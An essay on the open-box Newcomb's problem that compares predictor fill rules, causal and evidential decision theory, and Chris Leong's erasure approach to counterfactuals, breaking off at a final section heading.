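# The open-box Newcomb's problem and the limits of the erasure approach to counterfactuals

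## The problem with both boxes open

The open-box Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts. An agent faces two transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent can see which. The agent may take the large box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the large box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. The question is whether an agent that sees the million should leave the $1,000.

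Some writers call the puzzle the transparent Newcomb's problem. When the predictor is perfect, only one of the two acts is consistent with what the agent sees, so it is unclear what "choosing otherwise" could mean. The erasure approach to counterfactuals is one attempt to supply the missing alternative. It removes information from the description of the problem until more than one act is consistent with what remains.

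In the original Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008), the large box is opaque, and the predictor has filled it if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Taking only the large box is called "one-boxing", and taking both is called "two-boxing". In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The case for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who two-box nearly always leave with $1,000. The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already gone, and taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000 whether the large box is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 against nothing).

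Opening the large box doesn't change any of these sums, but the agent now knows which pair it is choosing between. When the agent can see the million, the second argument looks even harder to resist. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard theories of rational choice, both recommend two-boxing here, although they disagree when the large box is closed.

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, presented a version with transparent boxes in which the predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw the million. Yudkowsky and Soares list his book among the works that explored ideas like their own. Philosophers had discussed letting the agent look in the box well before Drescher. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a variant, "Viewcomb", in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a small fee to choose without looking. He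 cites half a dozen earlier discussions of versions of it, the oldest by Gibbard and Harper (1978). Wells's predictor forecasts only whether the agent will one-box or two-box, whereas Drescher's forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. For some agents, only Drescher's kind of prediction is possible.

### Counterfactuals, policies and updating

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were otherwise. Gibbard and Harper (1981, reprinted from 1978) base their theory of choice on such statements in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They hold that a person weighing a major decision should consider, for each possible act, propositions of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". He will perform only one of the acts, so the propositions about the others describe things that never happen. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's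 problem is about which of these propositions are true. One side accepts "If I were to take both boxes, the large one would be empty", while the other replies that the large box would contain whatever it contains now.

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, including observations it never makes. With two possible observations (full, empty) and two possible acts, there are four policies, which *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names. The one-boxer takes only the large box whatever it sees, and the two-boxer always takes both. The conformist one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one, so its act matches the prediction the box seems to show. The rebel does the reverse, two-boxing on a full box and one-boxing on an empty one. An agent that wants money has no obvious reason to be a rebel, since a rebel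 facing an empty box gets nothing, but the policy is useful for testing whether the predictor's instructions make sense.

An agent that updates revises its probabilities to reflect what it has observed, then evaluates its options. If it thought the large box 50% likely to be full and then sees the million, it becomes certain that the box is full and evaluates its acts on that basis. An agent can instead rank whole policies by the probabilities it held before it looked. The two procedures can recommend different acts in the open-box problem, but not in the closed-box problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before it acts.

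A perfect predictor is never wrong about what it predicts, and a fallible one has some error rate. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, deliberately uses a fallible predictor. It has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or alternatively it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. Everyone who saw a full box one-boxed, which confirms the predictions about them. Some of those who saw an empty box indignantly insisted that they would have left the $1,000 if the million had been there. Nobody can check this directly, because the million was not there. A perfect predictor in the open-box problem must therefore also be right about what agents would have done in situations they never reached.

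### Three rules for filling the box

"The predictor fills the box if it predicts one-boxing" is clear enough when the box is closed. Once the agent can see inside, its act may depend on what it sees, and the instruction splits into at least three fill rules:

- **Full-box rule.** The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box.
- **Either-way rule.** The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box whatever it saw.
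- **Actual-act rule.** The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will in fact one-box.

With a perfect predictor, the four policies fare as follows.

| Policy | Act on full / on empty | Full-box rule | Either-way rule | Actual-act rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one-box / one-box | sees full, earns $1,000,000 | sees full, earns $1,000,000 | sees full, earns $1,000,000 |
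| Conformist | one-box / two-box | sees full, earns $1,000,000 | sees empty, earns $1,000 | undetermined: full and $1,000,000, or empty and $1,000 |
| Two-boxer | two-box / two-box | sees empty, earns $1,000 | sees empty, earns $1,000 | sees empty, earns $1,000 |
| Rebel | two-box / one-box | sees empty, earns $0 | sees empty, earns $0 | impossible: no filling obeys the rule |

The last column goes wrong because the actual-act rule is circular. Write *s* for the state of the large box, full or empty, and π(*s*) for the act that policy π assigns to that state. The rule then requires that

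*s* = full if and only if π(*s*) = one-box,

and *s* stands on both sides. For the one-boxer the right-hand side is true whatever *s* is, so the box must be full, and for the two-boxer it is false whatever *s* is, so the box must be empty. The conformist one-boxes exactly when the box is full. Its condition reduces to "*s* is full if and only if *s* is full", which holds for both states and so selects neither. The rebel one-boxes exactly when the box is empty, and its condition reduces to "*s* is full if and only if *s* is empty", which nothing satisfies.

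More computing power would not help the predictor with the rebel. If it predicts one-boxing, it must fill the box, and the rebel then takes both boxes. If it predicts two-boxing, it must leave the box empty, and the rebel then takes only one. Arbital concludes that no predictor can follow the actual-act rule for every possible agent. Allowing for errors would not help either, because the predictor would be wrong about the rebel every time. Wells's Viewcomb uses the actual-act rule and avoids this problem only because each agent he discusses who looks inside the box does the same thing whatever it finds there.

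The full-box rule is not circular in this way. It requires that *s* = full if and only if π(full) = one-box, and π(full) does not depend on the actual state of the box, so every policy determines exactly one value of *s*. The same is true of the either-way rule, which depends on both π(full) and π(empty).

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a predictor that simulates the agent. If the predictor runs one simulation, in front of a full box, and fills the real box when the simulated agent one-boxes, it follows the full-box rule. It could instead look for a state of the box that agrees with the agent's act, showing the simulated agent one state and trying the other only if the act doesn't agree with the first. Whether the conformist ends up rich or poor then depends on which state the predictor tries first. The rebel contradicts both states, so the predictor needs a default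 that the rule does not supply. A perverse test would simulate the agent only in front of an empty box. The rebel passes it, finds the million, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, more than any policy earns in the table above. The details of the fill rule are therefore part of the problem, and an argument about what the agent should do can fail just because two people have different rules in mind.

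From here on, the predictor follows the full-box rule, as it does in Drescher's and Arbital's versions. This rule is possible to obey, and it makes the million depend only on what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Under the either-way rule, an agent can earn the million only if it would also leave the $1,000 behind when the other box is empty, and whether that is sensible is a separate question.

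### Why a full box leaves only one act

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the agent sees the million. It follows in a few steps that the agent will one-box:

1. The agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box, so the large box is full.
2. By the full-box rule, the box is full only if the predictor predicted that the agent would one-box on seeing a full box. So the predictor did predict this.
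3. A perfect predictor is never wrong. So the agent would indeed one-box on seeing a full box.
4. The agent is seeing a full box now. So it will one-box.

The table gives the same result by elimination. Under this rule, the one-boxer and the conformist are the only policies that ever encounter a full box, and both one-box when they do.

The argument shows that four claims cannot all be true together: the predictor is perfect, it follows the full-box rule, the agent sees the million, and the agent takes both boxes. No step in the argument involves anything compelling the agent, since the predictor has left and the money exerts no force.

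This result depends on the agent seeing the million as well as on perfect prediction. If the box is closed and the predictor is perfect, two combinations remain possible: a full box with one-boxing, and an empty box with two-boxing. The agent does not know which is actual, so it can still compare them. Seeing the million rules out the second. Seeing an empty box would still leave the agent a choice. It could infer that it would have two-boxed on seeing a full box, but that does not settle what it will do now, since it could either two-box, like the two-boxer, or one-box, like the rebel.

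A full box thus indicates what the agent will later do, and Arbital describes a way to exploit this, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. Suppose the agent has until the evening to choose, and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, ends the day higher. If it finds the large box full in the morning, it can buy options that pay out when shares rise. Arbital's predictor is fallible, so the full box is only strong evidence that the index will rise. With a perfect predictor and a firm resolution, the full box would entail that the index rises.

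A decision problem is trivial, in the sense used here, if its description, taken literally, is consistent with only one act. The open-box problem with a perfect predictor and a visible million is trivial in this sense. The agent will one-box, so advice can't change what it does. But how an agent is disposed to choose still affects how much it earns. The table shows that agents who would one-box on a full box earn $1,000,000, while agents who would two-box on it earn $1,000 or nothing. The difficulty is how to put this as a question to an agent who can already see the money.

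To decide what the agent should do, one would normally work out what would happen if it one-boxed and what would happen if it two-boxed, and recommend the better option. But no possible situation fits the whole description and also has the agent taking both boxes. Ordinary logic can't tell us what would happen if it did. If "if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000" means only that the agent doesn't two-box or that it gets $1,001,000, then it is true because the agent doesn't two-box. "If the agent two-boxes, it gets nothing" is true for the same reason. Probability theory doesn't help either, since calculating the expected value of two-boxing given a full box would require conditioning on an event of probability zero. When Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what an evidential decision theorist does in front of the full box, they have to assume that she gives two-boxing a nonzero prior probability.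 Arbital makes its predictor fallible for a similar reason, to avoid what it calls a "distracting problem of conditioning on a visible impossibility". An agent who imagines taking both boxes can then suppose that the predictor made a mistake. The erasure approach instead tries to deal with the impossibility itself.

Saying what two-boxing would yield therefore requires dropping part of the problem's description, and the answer depends on which part is dropped. If the agent still sees the million and the predictor is wrong this once, two-boxing yields $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. If the predictor is still perfect and the large box is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000, which is $999,000 less than one-boxing. The description rules out both situations and does not settle which one "if the agent had taken both boxes" refers to.

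## Why causal and evidential decision theory take both boxes

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes when the agent sees a full box, but they use different calculations, and the evidential calculation is undefined if the predictor is perfect.

Both theories recommend the act with the highest expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Write *x* for what the agent has observed and *v*(*a*, *s*) for the money that act *a* brings in when the large box is in state *s*. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two formulas side by side. For the two boxes, and with the observation included, they come to:

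- **Causal:** *U*(*a*) = P(full | *x*) × *v*(*a*, full) + P(empty | *x*) × *v*(*a*, empty)
- **Evidential:** *V*(*a*) = P(full | *a*, *x*) × *v*(*a*, full) + P(empty | *a*, *x*) × *v*(*a*, empty)

The evidential formula differs from the causal one only in conditioning on the act *a*, which makes the act count as evidence about the box. The causal formula omits *a* because the act cannot affect what the predictor did earlier.

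With the box closed and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the evidential and causal formulas recommend different acts. On the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The causal formula uses the same probability of a full box for both acts, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever that probability is. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) puts the threshold for this conflict at an accuracy of 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

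If the box is open and the observation *x* is a million dollars, P(full | *x*) is 1, and conditioning on the act as well can't raise it. Yudkowsky and Soares apply both theories' formulas to this case, and each gives $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing. One-boxing is evidence that a closed box is full, but an evidential agent who can see the money learns nothing more about the contents from its choice. If the box is visibly empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Followers of both theories therefore take both boxes whatever they see, which makes them two-boxers in the table of policies.

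*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023), however, models the problem with transparent boxes and concludes, "perhaps surprisingly", that evidential decision theory still recommends one-boxing. It scores an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging over everything compatible with that, without first conditioning on the agent seeing the million. This calculation is right for an agent who hasn't looked yet, but it doesn't show that leaving $1,000 behind is good news for an agent who already sees the money.

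### When the predictor cannot err

Let *q* be the agent's prior probability that it would two-box on seeing a full box, and ε the predictor's error rate. Such an agent finds the box full only if the predictor slips, so "two-box and full" has probability *q*ε. The evidential value of two-boxing in front of the full box is then

(*q*ε × $1,001,000) / *q*ε.

As long as the predictor's error rate ε is above zero, it cancels, and the answer is $1,001,000 no matter how small ε is. At ε = 0, the expression is zero divided by zero, so the value is undefined in evidential decision theory.

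Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that an agent doesn't consider an act of probability zero. With a perfect predictor, that leaves the evidential agent only one-boxing, so it one-boxes without comparing any acts. The predictor foresees this, so the million is there. They point out that, by the same convention, an agent that is certain it will pick up a $1 bill rather than a $100 bill picks up the $1. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, holds that someone who gives an act zero credence is no longer deliberating about it. He has in mind a person who is already sure what he will do. In the open-box problem, the agent's certainty comes from seeing what is in the box, and it may not have made up its mind yet.

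The causal calculation still works, because it never divides by the probability of two-boxing. But it requires the agent to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper accept this. They count "if I did otherwise, the predictor would have predicted it" as false even when the predictor is "infallible", meaning that it always in fact predicts correctly. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English conditionals work this way, since we happily say that a man obsessive about his eight hours' sleep would have gone to bed at ten if he had got up at six. But it allows that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the kind of conditional their theory uses.

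Versions of the problem that allow a small chance of error avoid these difficulties. Everitt and colleagues' general framework allows for error by requiring every act to have positive probability in every hidden state of the world, since otherwise the agent could not deliberate about that act. A perfect predictor violates this requirement because its forecast is a hidden state in which some act has probability zero.

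The usual verdict that evidential decision theory takes both boxes assumes that the agent trusts its eyes far more than it trusts the predictor. Suppose the predictor errs with probability ε, and the agent sees an empty box as full with some tiny probability δ. If the agent supposes it will two-box and sees what looks like a million, either the predictor was wrong or the agent misread the box. For small error rates, the probability that the money is really there is about ε / (ε + δ). Two-boxing beats one-boxing only if that exceeds 0.999, so ε must be about a thousand times larger than δ. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent must misread an empty box less than about once in 100,000 looks, which is plausible. But if the predictor improves while the agent's eyesight stays the same, the evidential agent eventually switches to one-boxing.

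### The money is in sight

Most people who have thought about the problem take both boxes. The agent can see $1,001,000 and can leave with all of it or with all but $1,000. The predictor has gone, the million will not vanish if the agent also takes the other box, and leaving the $1,000 behind gains the agent nothing. The choice involves no probabilities, unlike in the closed problem, where the two-boxer has to reason about a box whose contents nobody in the room knows.

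Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, gives the best general version of this thought. He imagines two boxes with identical contents, $100 each if a predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 each if it expected you to take the right one. An evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who could see into both boxes would find this baffling, since the right box holds the same amount and is free. Gallow argues that the evidentialist confuses control over what to believe with control over what is the case, and he proposes evaluating the choice from the perspective of someone better informed. In the open-box problem the agent already has that perspective, so even the evidentialist takes both boxes.

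Yudkowsky and Soares reject two-boxing in the open-box problem but call it the most common view. I know of no poll on this version, though a 2009 survey of philosophers asked about the original Newcomb's problem.

According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 19 of 31 specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. Philosophers overall also favoured two boxes, by 31.4% to 21.3%, with nearly half choosing neither option. The sample of specialists is small, but the majority should only grow when the box is open, because one-boxers who follow evidential decision theory would then take both boxes.

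### Why two-boxers never see the million

But agents who would two-box on a full box end up poorer on average. With a 99% predictor, they average $11,000, while agents who would one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one average $990,010. If the predictor is perfect, no agent who would two-box on a full box gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from utility and rest most of their case on it. They argue that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one you would hide from your own daughter so that she didn't end up poorer.

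In the closed problem, evidentialists use this argument against causalists. *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, as writing that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. The open-box problem matters to the dispute between the two theories because the argument also applies to evidentialists. Evidentialists get rich in the closed problem, and causalists do better in cases where an act is merely a symptom of something bad, but neither theory comes out ahead when the boxes are open. Followers of both leave with $1,000, while someone who leaves the small box alone gets the million.

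An evidentialist even has reason to avoid looking. If the predictor forecasts what she will do blindfolded, wearing one returns her to the closed problem, where she expects $990,000 instead of $11,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. The causalist would pay nothing, because he takes both boxes either way.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) describes a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Both had played an earlier round with transparent cups. The right cup held $10, and the left cup held $100 only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $10. Erica's and Chloe's left cups were empty. Fred's held $100, and he took only that. Erica agrees that Fred should have taken the $10 too, even though he ended up richer than she did. She says that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence about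 what was in the cups. Chloe replies that she and Erica also faced different choices with the closed boxes, because Erica had a million dollars in front of her and Chloe didn't.

They disagree about which comparison is fair. On our figures, Erica compares the one-boxers' average of $990,000 with the two-boxers' $11,000. Chloe asks what a one-boxer would have averaged with the boxes that two-boxers get. The answer is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, which is $1,000 less than the two-boxers make. Erica's position is consistent, but it gives her no argument against the causalist in the open-box problem, and she can't appeal to Fred's winnings without giving up her own verdict on him.

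Lewis replied for two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He did not expect this to persuade his opponents. He argued that a predictor cannot announce a rich reward for acting against the evidential theory, because the announcement would make the rewarded act good news, and the theory would then recommend it. His proof assumes that the agent, while choosing, still expects the prediction to match whatever they do. An agent who can already see the million doesn't expect that. On Lewis's own formula, one-boxing is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, and that probability is already 1. So in the open-box problem, evidentialists, like causal theorists, can see in advance that the predictor rewards people disposed to choose against their theory, and they need the same reply Lewis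 gave.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, disputes the assumption that one-boxers do better. Many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class would also one-box with transparent boxes, so they were not evidentialists. They thought that being committed to one-boxing makes the million more likely. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. It has the same boxes and options as the closed problem, but a demon has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and has put a million in the opaque box only if you would two-box there. Schwarz says in a comment below the post that everyone should take both boxes in Revenge. People who would one-box in Newcomb's problem then get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

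The demon could just as well ask what you would do in front of a full, open box. With perfect prediction, a one-boxer who meets the open-box problem once and its Revenge once makes $1,001,000, while a two-boxer makes $1,002,000. One-boxers come out ahead only if at least slightly more than half of the encounters are open-box problems. Schwarz sees no reason to expect that, since the two demons are about equally far-fetched.

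One reason, according to a commenter on the post, is that people judge each other's trustworthiness all the time and reward those they expect to pass up some money, whereas almost nobody rewards a stranger for being someone who would take it all. That seems right, although a second commenter doubts that such cases are really Newcomb's problem, since people also care about their integrity and reputation.

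The other defence is that Revenge is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing before Schwarz's post, allow that a problem is unfair if it pays people for the procedure they use to decide, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They deny that Newcomb's predictor does this, since it pays people for what they will do. Schwarz replies that his demon is no different. He doesn't discuss one asymmetry, which is that in Newcomb's problem the predicted act is the one you are now choosing, while in Revenge you are paid for an act in some other problem, and nothing you could choose now would have earned you the million. Whether that makes Revenge unfair depends on whether one is assessing a choice or a standing disposition, and Schwarz's target was the disposition.

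Schwarz's argument succeeds against the claim that a disposition to one-box is better in general, because nobody can establish that without saying how often each kind of predictor occurs. But he grants that one-boxers are very likely to do better in Newcomb's problem, and the same calculation applies when the boxes are open. He also grants that someone who could bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, though he adds that she would then be carrying out a plan and no longer deciding. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes when she sees the million.

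## How the erasure approach works

Chris Leong argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that a complete description of the world, including every atom of the agent, would contain exactly one decision. Leong therefore prefers to say that agents "implement" decisions, because "making" one suggests that the outcome was open until the agent settled it. Since a complete description contains no alternatives, anyone who wants to compare alternatives has to "forget or at least pretend to forget" part of what they know about the agent.

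A description can cause this trouble even when it is far from complete. If we know that an agent always picks the option worth most, and no two options tie, we already know what it will do. The only answer to "What should it do?" is then "the one thing consistent with what we know". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a related difficulty for an agent that is part of the world it is modelling. It may be unclear to such an agent how to consider acting differently, particularly if the world also contains copies of it.

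Leong had argued in an earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, that the alternatives depend more on what someone knows than on the physical state of the world. In that game, two players, Ann and Bob, each choose A or B. Each earns 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. In the version Leong gives in January 2019, a predictor knows that both will choose A. It tells Ann that Bob will choose A, and it tells Bob that Ann will choose the same as he does. Both statements are true. When Ann imagines choosing B, she still assumes Bob chooses A, because that is what she was told. When Bob imagines choosing B, he assumes Ann chooses B too, because he was told that her choice will match his. So Bob sees Ann's choice as linked to his, but Ann sees no such link, although they are in the same game.

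On Leong's original view, an agent considers every world consistent with its knowledge and picks the best. This fails when the agent can see the million, because its knowledge then leaves only worlds in which it one-boxes. Leong therefore amended his view so that, in such cases, the alternatives must be consistent with an imagined state of knowledge. We construct this state by erasing specific information from the agent's actual knowledge and leaving the rest unchanged.

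### Raw and decision counterfactuals

Leong distinguishes two ways of imagining that an agent had acted differently. A raw counterfactual is an alternative world that is consistent throughout, including its past. We construct one by taking a causal model of the actual world and changing whatever is needed to make it consistent. A decision counterfactual, which Leong attributes to causal decision theory, changes only the act and leaves the past as it was. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose you defect, and we ask what would have happened if you had cooperated. In the decision counterfactual, you are still the kind of person who defects, but at the moment of choice you "magically cooperate".

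The difference usually doesn't matter. A shopper who bought rye bread may wonder what a wheat loaf would have cost, and the price is the same whether we imagine a sudden whim or a lifelong taste for wheat. Leong accepts decision counterfactuals in such cases as an approximation, because nobody has the data to rework a person's whole history. The approximation fails when making the past consistent with the decision would change something that affects the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is part of that past, and its prediction depends on what kind of agent it is studying.

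Suppose an agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 from a perfect predictor. In the decision counterfactual, the agent takes both boxes, the million is still there, and it leaves with $1,001,000. In the raw counterfactual, it was a two-boxer all along, the predictor foresaw this, and the agent leaves with $1,000. The description of the open-box problem does not determine which of these sums is correct. Leong chooses $1,000, arguing that "inconsistent models could not have been".

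A world in which a habitual defector cooperates once is possible. It becomes inconsistent only if we also hold fixed everything that made the person defect, along with laws of nature that allow no exceptions. Gibbard and Harper accepted that their kind of conditional makes the predictor wrong. The same difficulty arises for any act in a deterministic world, with or without a predictor. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) presents it as a puzzle about claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. A blog post on that paper, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains that if you had chosen differently, it seems that no law of nature would have failed and that the universe would have begun in the same way. Under deterministic laws it is hard to keep both claims. Gallow thinks he can, but the post expresses doubt.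 Leong's raw counterfactuals give up the unchanged past, which is a small drawback if we want to compare kinds of agent and a larger one if we want to know what the person in the room can bring about.

Leong best explains why he accepts that drawback in a later post, *Reference Post: Trivial Decision Theory Problem* (2020). A student with an exam in a week reasons that the result has been settled since the start of time, and so goes to the beach. Leong replies that we can consider either the actual world, where the student has one act and one result, or a set of imagined worlds, where there are several acts, each with its own result. The student has mixed the two, letting the act vary while keeping the result fixed. Leong thinks causal decision theorists make much the same mistake when they suppose they can change their decision while the prediction stays fixed. He prefers to speak of "shifting"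 from one counterfactual to another rather than changing a decision, because this makes it clear that the prediction differs between the two worlds without backward causation.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, lets the prediction vary with the act, so Leong thinks it is closer to correct. But it still requires supposing that the agent's decision procedure gives an output it does not give. Leong would instead find a different procedure that does give that output and substitute it wherever the original occurs. The replacement has to resemble the original in certain respects, but he doesn't say which.

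### Judging the agent from outside

Whether a problem needs erasure depends partly on who is asking. In what Leong calls an external problem, an observer outside the story asks which decision earns most. The observer wants the agent to do well, but the agent may want anything or follow any rule. In a reflective problem, the agent knows its own source code in full and asks which decision earns most for an agent that maximises earnings. This added condition can rule out all the options but one.

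In the closed-box problem with a perfect predictor, the observer knows the contents of the small box, the fill rule and the predictor's record, but not how the agent decides. This information is consistent with two worlds, one where the agent one-boxes and the large box is full, and one where the agent two-boxes and the large box is empty. Both are raw counterfactuals, and the payoff depends only on the act, so the observer can compare them directly and prefer one-boxing. The observer does not have to erase any information, because the problem description does not include the agent's choice.

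Counterfactuals are harder for an agent that knows its own code. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* (Leong, March 2020) describes an agent whose decision theory always makes it one-box in Newcomb's problem. It makes little sense to ask what that agent would have earned by two-boxing, because there is no consistent world in which it two-boxes. An observer can still use the agent's theory to evaluate other agents, some of whom do two-box.

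The same post applies this to the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. Abram Demski objected that the story is inconsistent if everyone in it follows evidential decision theory, because they would all choose whatever that theory favours and the lesion could not affect how often they smoke. Leong agrees, but sees nothing wrong with an outside evidentialist applying the theory to a population that does not follow it.

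This easy solution does not work when the box is open. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's reasoning may still be able to tell what it will do, because the story now includes the fact that the agent sees the million.

### Erasing the sight of the million

Leong explains his procedure through examples and never lists its steps. They amount to this:

1. List the facts that the description of the problem supplies.
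2. Find the worlds consistent with all of them.
3. See which acts the agent performs in those worlds. If both acts occur, compare the payoffs straight away.
4. If only one act occurs, remove facts until both do.
5. Compare what the agent receives in the worlds that remain, and endorse the act that goes with the larger sum.

The set notation below is a reconstruction, not Leong's own. Let *F* be the set of facts, *W*(*F*) the set of worlds where they all hold, and *A*(*F*) the set of acts the agent performs in those worlds. A problem is trivial if *A*(*F*) has only one member. Removing facts can add worlds but never removes any, so we look for a subset *E* of *F* such that *A*(*F* ∖ *E*) contains both acts. The value *u*(*a*) of an act *a* is the amount the agent receives in the worlds of *W*(*F* ∖ *E*) where it does *a*. This is well defined only if the amount is the same in all of those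 worlds.

In the open-box problem, *F* contains the facts that the small box holds $1,000, the full-box rule applies, the predictor is perfect, and the agent sees the million. So the agent one-boxes in every world in *W*(*F*).

The natural first step is to erase what we know about the agent's decision. We must also erase the knowledge that the agent sees the million, because we could otherwise infer the decision from it. Leong also describes erasing these in the reverse order, starting with the knowledge that the box is full, and gets the same result. This leaves two worlds to compare. In one, the agent sees a full box, one-boxes and receives $1,000,000. In the other, the agent sees an empty box, two-boxes and receives $1,000.

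Comparing the two worlds requires one further change. The original question was about an agent looking at a million dollars, but the agent in the second world is looking at an empty box. If we cared only about agents who see the million, we would have to discard the second world and would have only one act left to evaluate. Leong therefore widens the concern to "the agent at the end of the problem", whatever it has seen. One-boxing then wins by $999,000.

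The evaluator does the forgetting, so nobody has to persuade the agent in the room that it hasn't seen the money. One commenter thought agents themselves should be able to handle such problems. Leong replied that he would be happy for now with a clear criterion by which an outsider could say whether an agent had decided well.

Neither world contains the $1,001,000 payoff that led causal and evidential decision theory to recommend two-boxing. If we instead erased the assumption that the predictor is perfect and kept the observation that the box contains $1 million, that payoff would be available and two-boxing would win. The five steps permit either erasure. Leong calls his own choice "natural", and his conclusion in favor of one-boxing depends on that judgment.

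The January account also has a gap. Leong says the reward depends only on whether the agent ultimately one-boxes or two-boxes. But erasing the sight of the million brings back the rebel, who one-boxes on an empty box and gets nothing. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 in some of the remaining worlds and $0 in another, so *u*(one-box) is not well defined. Leong does allow, in the November 2019 post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, that an agent facing an empty box may take either option.

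The repair is to sort agents by what they would do if they saw a full box. Those who would one-box receive $1,000,000, and those who would two-box receive at most $1,000, so the approach still recommends one-boxing. But this requires saying what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, a situation that never occurs with a perfect predictor. The predictor needs the same information to follow its rule, which is how Leong noticed the difficulty in January. He refers to his earlier *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, in which the predictor considers the agent's response to an input that represents the impossible situation.

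### An example with later offers

Forgetting everything about how the agent decides has caused no problems so far, but Leong gives an extension of the open-box problem in which it does. If the agent one-boxes, it later chooses between $1,000 and $2,000. If it two-boxes, it later chooses between nothing and $10 million.

Leave the rebel and the conformist aside, so that each agent does the same at the boxes whatever it sees, and erase everything about the agent's decision process. The remaining worlds come to these totals:

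| At the boxes | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Two-box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $10,000,000 | $10,001,000 |

If we know nothing about the agent, two-boxing could be the worst choice in the table or the best. One-boxing has no single value either, though its possible values differ by only $1,000. We can't rank the two acts until we know what the agent will do with the later offer.

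Remembering that the agent maximises its earnings would let us value the later choice, but it would also make the problem trivial again. The agent would take the $2,000 or the $10 million, and two-boxing would come out ahead by $8,999,000. But an agent that maximises its earnings at the later offer presumably does so at the boxes too. We could then infer that it will two-box, which would leave no worlds in which it one-boxes.

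We might assume only that the agent maximises at the later offer, and leave its choice at the boxes open. The calculation then works, and an outside observer can consistently imagine such an agent. But if we imagine it one-boxing, we are imagining a maximiser that fails to maximise in the very choice we are examining, which is uncomfortably close to imagining the defector who magically cooperates.

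Leong's solution is to "collapse" the decisions and evaluate whole policies. A policy specifies what the agent takes at the boxes, from the smaller offer, and from the larger offer. Each decision has two options, so there are eight policies. An agent receives only one of the offers, so the eight policies produce only the four totals in the table, and each policy has exactly one total. The observer no longer needs to know that the agent is a maximiser, so it is safe to erase that knowledge. The observer then picks the policy that earns the most, which is to two-box and then take the $10 million.

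Leong leaves these sums to the reader. They imply that an agent with the best policy finds the large box empty, because the predictor knows it would two-box. Seeing the million is bad news in this version, because it means the agent will one-box and end up at least $8,999,000 poorer than it might have been.

In the simple problem, Leong could assign a value to a single act. In this example, only a complete plan has a value, and it must include a response to an offer the agent will never receive. A commenter asked how forgetting differed from an updateless approach, which evaluates policies without first updating probabilities on what the agent has seen. Leong answered that updateless decision theory takes as given which choices go with which predictions, and that he was trying to work out where those links come from. He expected any solution to fit within updateless decision theory.

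### Leong's claims for the method

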